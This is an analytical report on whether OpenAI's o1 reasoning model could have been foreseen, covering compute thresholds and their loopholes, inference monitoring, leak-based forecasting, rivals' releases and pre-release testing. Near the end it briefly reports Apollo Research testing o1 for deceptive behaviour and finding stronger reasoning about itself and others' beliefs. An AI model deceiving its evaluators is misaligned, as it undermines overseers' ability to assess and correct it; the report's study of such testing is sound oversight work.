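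Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. With a base model of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, OpenAI would have had to use another 8 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning for the law to cover o1. That is about 800 times the 10²³ or so that outside estimates suggest it used.

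A separate total for post-training might do better, since the same increase is easier to see in a smaller total. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes such a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and, separately, post-training runs above 10²³. The second limit matches the estimate for o1's reasoning training. But developers of that period typically spent about 1% of their pretraining compute on post-training, which for a model of this size is 2 × 10²³. A post-training total would therefore have risen from about 2 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²³, and a regulator could easily have attributed the rise to an increase in ordinary fine-tuning. Only a separate entry for reinforcement learning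 on chains of thought would have stood out, and few people outside the labs would have thought to ask for that in 2023.

### Closing the ways round a threshold

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos considered how a developer could build a stronger model while staying under a legal threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, they describe four routes and suggest an adjustment for each:

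| Route | Estimated effect | Proposed adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute | Count fine-tuning in the US total when it passes 15% |
| Using an existing model to train a new one | Up to 10 times less training compute | Lower the thresholds tenfold for such models |
| Adding new parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% less training compute | Lower the thresholds to about half, or to a fifth to be cautious |
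| Spending more inference compute than usual | 2 to 3 orders of magnitude replace about 2 of training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The fine-tuning rule would not have flagged o1, since its reasoning training used only about a thirtieth of the cut-off. The inference rule would have flagged it if o1's chains of thought were about 30 times longer than ordinary answers, as Ord found for a later model. In that case, the rule would have multiplied the model's training compute by 10 to 30, raising it from 2 × 10²⁵ to between 2 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold.

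The rule would also have flagged many other cases. In their worked example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations normally uses about 10¹¹ operations per request. GPT-3, which took less training, needs about 3 × 10¹¹ to produce a single token. A plain answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore more than three orders of magnitude above that baseline, so the rule can't work until someone decides how long a normal answer is. (The example also treats a rise from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as three orders of magnitude, when it is four.) Even with a sensible baseline, a customer who asked GPT-4 for 100 answers to one question would have pushed it past the threshold in 2023. GPT-4 could indeed do more than its training compute suggested, but the rule would have given the same warning for a year and a half before o1 and then again on the day o1 appeared.

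Before o1, California considered a compute threshold tied to expected performance. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a draft of Senate Bill 1047 dated 16 May 2024 covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. If reasoning methods improve performance about as much as ten times more pretraining compute, as Epoch AI estimates, o1 would have qualified. But as of late December 2024 no known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could have said what score o1 had to match. The legislature replaced the clause in the final version, and Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days after OpenAI released o1-preview.

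### Tracking chips and spending

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the world's total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Chipmakers had the exact sales figures at the time, and outsiders could estimate them roughly from company accounts. Anyone who did so in 2024, the year o1 came out, would have found growth slowing.

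World totals are also a poor guide to one company's plans, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Figures for single companies are a better guide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented new estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A sudden shift in OpenAI's compute towards research in early 2024 would have been useful to know about, though it would not have shown what the research was.

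Outsiders probably could not have detected even that much. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* says that developers rarely disclose their chips, so its researchers often have to infer compute from electric power capacity and spending. These inputs are far too coarse to pick up a training run the size of o1's. In an example calculation, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10²³ operations take about 56,000 chip-hours. Nvidia reported using 140,000 chip-hours for a reasoning phase of about the same size. A company with 10,000 such chips could finish in six to fourteen hours.

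Spending has the same problem, because the same dollar can pay for pretraining, experiments or answers to customers. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending was also growing faster before o1, a forecaster who took fast growth as a sign of a coming breakthrough would have expected it from Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

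Epoch AI's newest measure, the Inference Performance Index (listed in *Our latest work* among its reports for November 2026), is more closely tied to inference. It compares chips on memory and on communication between chips, as well as on operations per second. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A 2023 version would have needed chip specifications, which manufacturers publish, and sales figures, which analysts could estimate.

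But growth in inference capacity largely follows the products that need it. Customers couldn't request thousands of hidden reasoning tokens until OpenAI sold a model that produced them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. That is good evidence that people now widely use models that write a lot, but it came 20 months after o1.

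### Measuring how people use a model

Counting the compute a model uses after its release would address the gap directly, but Ord sees a legal difficulty. The 2023 and 2024 thresholds separate models that might be dangerous from those that can't be, so a regulator needs to assess each model only once. If inference counts, the same model can be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another who pays for longer thinking, so the regulator has to monitor uses instead of models. Inference is also easy to spread over many sites, which makes it harder to track by watching the largest data centres.

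His suggested compromise is a rule that would cover every model with more than 10²⁶ operations of pretraining, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their post-training lets them make good use of heavy inference. This would have covered both o1 and DeepSeek's R1. It might also have given the longest notice of any rule considered here, because OpenAI would have had to declare the post-training, possibly months before the release. But anyone drafting the rule in 2023 would have needed to know which kind of post-training mattered, and so would already have had to foresee the shift to reasoning models.

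*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) gives the most detailed account of what regulators could measure at the point of use. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference by how close they are to practical use. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. The study rates counting the tokens in each request and reporting reasoning tokens separately as "currently deployable", because cloud providers already do both, the first for billing. It rates measuring the energy used by each request as speculative, because none of the providers surveyed offers it.

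"Currently deployable" means that a major provider runs the underlying technology, but a regulator may still be unable to trust the figures. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a determined state that runs its own models, and a second rater, who checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed exactly on five. The ratings are also for 2026. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and its cloud partner held the token counts for its models, and a regulator with full access to them would have found answers of ordinary length. Customers could not buy reasoning tokens until 12 September 2024, so the first counts of them would have come only with o1-preview's release.

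Testers' requests are a possible exception. At least two people outside the project were using Strawberry by 10 September, and if their requests went through the normal billing system, the logs would have contained unusually long replies to short questions. Those logs would have given a regulator days or weeks of warning, around the time The Information was already reporting the launch.

Ansari says the European, American and British threshold rules do not address inference. This is true of the compute that customers use, but the Commission's annex does count the inference a developer runs to generate private training data, including the answers a reasoning model writes during training.

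### Scoring a model at several budgets

Another way to account for inference is to test models at several inference budgets and plot the scores. Ruiloba Portilla built such curves from public test runs collected by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The method sorts runs into bands by training compute and by tokens written, then averages the ten best scores in each combination. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models in the 10²⁵ band needed about 111,300 tokens and models in the 10²⁴ band needed about 1.6 million. These are apparently totals for a whole run of the test, which would be about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question if the testers asked each of the 198 questions once.

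The post gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts don't support that figure:

log₁₀(1,600,000 ÷ 111,300) ≈ log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.16

A gap of 1.4 would need about 2.8 million tokens, so the printed figure's agreement with Ord's rule of thumb, which also gives about 1.4, is weaker than it might seem.

Models also differ in how much compute they use per token. By the square-root rule that Villalobos and Atkinson used, a model trained with ten times as much compute uses about 3.2 times as much per token. The smaller model would then need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, which is less than the 10 to 100 times they estimated in 2023. This figure is imprecise because each training band is half an order of magnitude wide, so two models in bands that start a factor of ten apart could differ in training compute by about 3 to 30 times. But the data do suggest that inference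 can replace a meaningful amount of training on this test.

It is unclear whether such curves would have warned anyone in 2023. Each point is an average over different models, including reasoning models released after o1, so the line doesn't show how one model responds to a larger budget. Ruiloba Portilla measures this response for two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times more training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, while on tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. These models didn't exist in 2024, but outsiders could already have done the same with GPT-4.

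Some redesigned compute measures would have given at least partial warning. The next table converts results from earlier in this report into points gained per tenfold increase in attempts, assuming a straight line between the two ends. For comparison, o1 gained about 30 points on the AIME from thinking for longer.

| Model and test | Who ran it | Attempts | How an answer counted | Points per tenfold increase |
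|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Game of 24 | Yao and colleagues, May 2023 | 1 to 100 | Any attempt right | 22.5 |
| Specialised Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH | Google, May 2024 | 1 to 256 | A second model chose | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek model, SWE-bench Lite | Brown and colleagues, July 2024 | 1 to 250 | Any attempt passed the tests | 16.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | Brown and colleagues, July 2024 | 100 to 10,000 | Best of three ways of choosing | 0.5 |
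| GPT-4o, AIME | OpenAI, September 2024 | 1 to 64 | Most common answer | 2.3 |

OpenAI published the GPT-4o figures together with o1, but any customer could have obtained them about four months earlier by paying for 960 answers, 64 to each of the 15 problems. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a result from the programming model AlphaCode, published in February 2022, 31 months before o1, in which ten times more samples improved performance about as much as five times more training compute. So from 2023, outsiders with paid access to GPT-4-class models and a test with known answers could have plotted scores against inference budget, an experiment they could not have run with capacity figures.

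The curve would have depended on how forecasters chose among the answers. A majority vote gave GPT-4o a nearly flat line on the AIME, while counting a problem as solved when any attempt is right gives a much steeper line on many tests. A careful forecaster would have plotted both lines and treated the gap between them as what a developer could gain from a good verifier, or from training the model to be right the first time, which is roughly the opportunity OpenAI took.

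Counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, though. On GPQA, which has four options per question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so the upper line would have climbed almost to 100% even for a model guessing at random. Programming tests and exams with open answers were better suited.

Even the best version of this curve would have been steep from May 2023 onwards, so it could not have shown when the shift would come. Nor could it have shown which developer would make it, since GPT-4 was on sale to everyone. The curve that mattered for o1 plots performance against the length of a single attempt. In 2023 and early 2024, nobody outside the labs could draw it over a wide range, because the models on sale could not make good use of a chain of thought many thousands of tokens long. Later data don't support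 watching the slope either. On every benchmark Ruiloba Portilla examined, the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens fell between the first half of 2024 and the second, when o1 appeared, though there were few test runs.

OpenAI had the model needed to produce the informative curve. Two people told Reuters they had watched demonstrations of Q* earlier in 2024, so a requirement to report scores at several compute budgets for models still in development could have given a regulator a version of that curve months before the release. The legal thresholds adopted since then in Europe and California are based on the number of operations and do not include scores at any budget.

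## How the warnings combined and who acted on them

In the summer of 2024, an outsider could read the leaks alongside the research papers, benchmark tables and essays, and sometimes one supplied information that another lacked. The table lists each indicator's first dated signal, how much notice it gave, and which parts of the event (method, developer, date and size) someone relying on it alone could have predicted.

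| Indicator | First dated signal | Days of notice | Parts it covered | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press leaks | Q* reports, 22 November 2023 | 295 | Developer at once; much of the method by July 2024; date from late August; size on MATH only | AGI "achieved internally"; GPT-5 by mid-2024 |
| Published experiments | Jones on Hex, April 2021 | About 1,250 | Method, in separate pieces | Tree search and step-level verifiers as the next step |
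| Public predictions | Noam Brown to Imbue, 9 February 2023 | 581 | Method; developer, from Brown's later posts | Tree search again |
| Scores at several compute budgets | GPT-4 results, May 2023 | About 480 | Half the method | Steep for 16 months before any product |
| Benchmark trends | None | 0 | Size on MATH only | A false all-clear, the supposed plateau |
| Counts of training compute | None | 0 | A list of companies able to do it | A false all-clear, since the totals had barely grown since GPT-4 |

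The earliest warnings were the least detailed. Only the press gave a usable date, and only the press and Brown's posts about his new job at OpenAI pointed to a developer.

Combining the indicators would have helped most in July 2024. A reader who combined Reuters's report about post-training with that month's sampling experiments could have predicted that OpenAI would release a model trained on its own reasoning, with large gains in maths and code and small gains in essay writing. That reader still could not have predicted the launch date or the model's AIME score.

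### One forecaster at three dates

Suppose an outsider is estimating the probability that, by the end of 2024, OpenAI will release a model that uses far more compute on hard questions and clearly beats OpenAI's earlier models in both maths and science. Before the Q* leak, the outsider, having seen the published experiments and Brown's posts, puts it at 5%. This number and those that follow are illustrative.

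It is easiest to update in odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A 5% chance is odds of 0.053. Each new report multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such a report would appear if the model were coming than if it were not. For a leak, this depends on whether the sources know what they are talking about. Let r be the chance that they do, and let L be the ratio for well-informed sources. Badly informed sources produce the same story either way, so

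likelihood ratio = r × L + (1 − r)

The outsider sets L at 4 for the November reports, because AI companies get excited about many projects that never become products. The July reports get 10, because they described the stage of training, demonstrations and a score above 90% on MATH. The August report gets 4, because it gave a launch plan but added little about how good the model was, and it said the launch might slip past the end of the year.

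Months without a release also lower the odds. If the release was equally likely on any day from 24 November 2023 to the end of 2024, there were 403 possible days at the start and only 169 left on 15 July, so the outsider multiplies the odds by 169 ÷ 403, or 0.42. By 27 August 126 days were left, so the outsider multiplies the odds again by 126 ÷ 169, or 0.75.

| Date | r = 20% | r = 50% | r = 80% |
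|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Q* leak | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 24 November 2023, after the leak | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 15 July 2024, ignoring that week's reports | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 15 July 2024, with them | 9% | 23% | 38% |
| 27 August 2024, ignoring that day's report | 7% | 18% | 31% |
| 27 August 2024, with it | 11% | 36% | 61% |

In the middle column, seven and a half months without further news cancelled the whole effect of the Q* leak. Outsiders who had forgotten about Q* by early July, as many had, were not wrong to do so.

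The July reports raised the odds most, multiplying them by 5.5 in the middle column, while the November and August reports multiplied them by 2.5 each. In percentage points, August added almost as much as July (about 18 each), because the same multiplier moves a probability further when it is already closer to 50%. August would have added more points than July if the outsider had set L at 5 for August. The November leak got the most attention but moved the estimate least, by about seven points.

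The outsider's estimate depends more on how reliable the leaks are assumed to be than on any single report, and the same news can lead to 11% or 61%. The record of other OpenAI leaks is too short to settle which column to use. Two days after the leak, Lambert gave a reason for the higher figures. He thought a fabricated leak was unlikely because almost everything at OpenAI had leaked before. That is a good argument that Q* existed, but the calculation depends on whether the project would succeed, and real projects often fail.

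Even with r at 100%, the final estimate is only 72%. Knowing the outcome also makes it too easy to choose generous ratios. The last step should be smaller if the people who spoke to The Information in August were repeating what others had told Reuters in July.

### Was the method the surprise, or how well it worked?

Someone who believes the right-hand column will think o1 was foreseeable, since researchers had published the main ideas and a leak had named OpenAI.

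The opposing view is that outsiders lacked evidence on whether the method would work broadly, which was the question that mattered. STaR's maths results had been poor, and most of the later successes came where a program could check the answers. Suppose an outsider was 90% sure that OpenAI would release the model that year but gave only a 30% chance that its gains would be broad. The chance of both would be 27%, and leaks that made the launch certain would raise it only to 30%.

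OpenAI's rivals had money at stake, so their behaviour is a test of these views. If the public evidence gave enough warning, well-funded competitors should have been working on reasoning models before September 2024.

| Developer | First public reasoning model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 |
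| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2024) claimed its model matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, and published its own chart of AIME scores rising with the length of the model's thinking. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the range as 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% with more than 100,000. That is at most about 23 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, compared with o1's 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. DeepSeek's model also did well in competitive programming but fell behind OpenAI's on GPQA Diamond, real-world coding tasks and logic puzzles. So a competitor could match the maths results within ten weeks, but matching OpenAI's model across a wider range of tasks took longer.

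DeepSeek probably had a head start, since ten weeks is a short time to invent a training method. In February 2024 it published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, in work on a small maths model. By July, Google had combined reinforcement learning with a proof checker in AlphaProof. For Anthropic there is only a rumour, which Lambert had heard by November 2023, that one or more of Google, Anthropic, Cohere and similar companies were building a huge dataset from step-by-step feedback or AI feedback. That work is related but not the same method.

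Qwen looks more like a follower. In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) called Qwen's model "clearly inspired" by o1. Qwen's *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024) gives only the month of release, not when the work began.

This evidence counts against the strongest form of the opposing view, that no outsider had any evidence. DeepSeek and Google had private results, perhaps encouraging ones, but nobody else could see them. None of the four companies released a reasoning model before OpenAI did, although Google had more resources than OpenAI and had published the closest result. The rivals had apparently judged the idea worth pursuing but weren't sure enough of it to rush out a product. Fast imitation after September doesn't favor either view, because competitors move faster once somebody has shown that a method works, whether or not they had already started.

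University researchers offer a cleaner comparison because they started after the release. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the first 26 days of an attempt to reproduce o1, from 12 September to 8 October. Without details of OpenAI's method, the team tried the ideas that commentators had favoured before the release, a step-level reward model and a tree of reasoning steps. They then turned the trees into long written solutions that kept the wrong turns, reflection and backtracking, and fine-tuned a model on 327 of them.

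On 500 MATH problems, this model scored about 8 points higher than the same model fine-tuned on ordinary solutions that went straight to the answer (8.4 points with one set of starting data and 8.0 with another). This was a small effect on a small model, nowhere near o1, and the team said it was not trying to match OpenAI's performance. But the base model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model, and one of the two datasets was the step labels OpenAI had released in 2023, so a university group could have run much the same experiment in the spring of 2024, before OpenAI gave the team a reason to try it in September.

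A similar thing happened on the forum LessWrong. In *OpenAI o1*, a discussion thread about the release, one reader wrote that they had bothered to work out how scores should grow with inference compute only after seeing OpenAI's chart. The reader imagined 100 questions of increasing difficulty and a model whose chance of solving question i in one attempt is

p(i) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(i − i₀)))

Here i₀ is the question that the model solves half the time, and k sets how sharply its chance of success falls on harder questions. The model makes N attempts and always recognises a correct answer. On hard questions, the chance p of solving question i in one attempt is close to e^(−k(i − i₀)), so with ten times as many attempts the model can solve another ln(10) ÷ k, or about 2.3 ÷ k, questions. The score therefore rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. A gain of 30 points for each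 tenfold increase implies k ≈ 0.077, and the reader had found by plotting that o1's curve matched values of k between 0.05 and 0.1.

Anyone could have done this algebra in 2021 and found the right shape for the curve. But it assumes a perfect verifier, and the size of the result depended on how good the verifier actually was, which only an experiment could show. The algebra therefore supports both views a little.

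People who had the ingredients mostly did nothing decisive with them until OpenAI published results across physics, chemistry, maths and code. On balance, the earlier lack of such broad results explains this behaviour better.

### What governments and testers had ready

Four months before o1, expert advice commissioned by governments already contained most of the relevant facts. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, had 75 contributors, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It attributed recent progress to more training compute, more training data, and better techniques. It projected that if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, and would use that compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently.

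The interim report discusses inference compute mainly as a cost of serving customers and does not list it as a way to make a model more capable. It notes that inference was growing because more people were using AI systems, that inference reportedly cost OpenAI $700,000 a day in April 2023, and that it produced 60% of the emissions from Google's AI infrastructure as of 2022.

The chapter on algorithms came much closer to o1. Under post-training, it covered "structured reasoning" and choosing the best of several responses, and repeated the familiar estimate that such techniques could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. It also noted that many researchers were trying to improve slow, "system 2" reasoning, that people often find better ways to use a model after its release, and that governance needed to take post-training into account. An official who read the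 chapter closely in May 2024 had reason to expect cheap improvements from such techniques. But the headline forecast was about training runs, as were the legal thresholds the United States and the European Union had adopted by then.

The advisers also wrote that if progress needed a major conceptual breakthrough, it could take many years, because such breakthroughs are rare and companies may struggle to apply them at scale. OpenAI's change did not need a new kind of network, so that warning did not apply, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance that sudden change was unlikely.

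The testing arrangements were newer. On 29 August 2024, 14 days before o1's release, the US government announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would get access to major new models before and after their release and planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

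The announcement did not mention reasoning models or inference compute, so it is not evidence that officials expected either, even though some had reportedly seen a demonstration of Strawberry that summer. On the day of o1's release, OpenAI said that it had recently formalised agreements with both institutes and had already given them early access to a research version of the model. It did not say when it had given them access or what they had found. The institutes therefore gained access shortly before o1's release, but had published no results that could have warned anyone else.

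Private testers had slightly more time. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the safety document published with the release, outside experts first got access in early August to look for dangerous behaviour. METR, whose time horizons appear earlier in this report, received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and the release version of o1-preview on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, so it had 14 days with the early version and six with the release version.

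METR ran the models as agents on tasks with many steps, and neither did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model. But METR said that in the time it had, it "could not confidently upper-bound" what they could do, for three reasons. The models reasoned and planned impressively. Small changes to the software around them, such as having o1-preview choose among several options at each step, improved results a lot. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable, and METR judged that few reflected a basic limit of the model. It thought that more inference compute or a little fine-tuning would have produced better scores.

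The independent group best placed to measure o1 had access to the model and still couldn't say how capable it was. Its test results alone would have suggested that little had changed.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found a change that none of the public forecasts had mentioned. On three groups of agent tasks that tested whether a model could reason about itself and about what others believe, o1-preview passed at medium difficulty and GPT-4o only at the easy level. Better reasoning may well help with such tasks, but people who had followed the maths scores were not tracking these abilities.

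In the LessWrong thread, one commenter said METR had about ten days to test the model. Another asked why testing should take any longer, since a tester could surely connect the model to existing software and run it. Others replied that testers first have to find and work around spurious failures. One worried that if it takes weeks to learn how to test each new kind of model, "the alarm bells may go off too late." Another wanted a law requiring a minimum testing period, with the results going to officials who could stop a release.

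The institutes published their own test of the stronger o1 in December. They shared their findings with OpenAI before the public release, as the agreements intended. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says the institutes again had limited time, and that the version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors.

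| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks (UK) | 57% | 58% |

On most of the tasks the institutes chose, o1 looked about as good as earlier models. The clearest gain was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved. The comparison models included o1-preview, so the right-hand column may already include part of the jump over GPT-4o.
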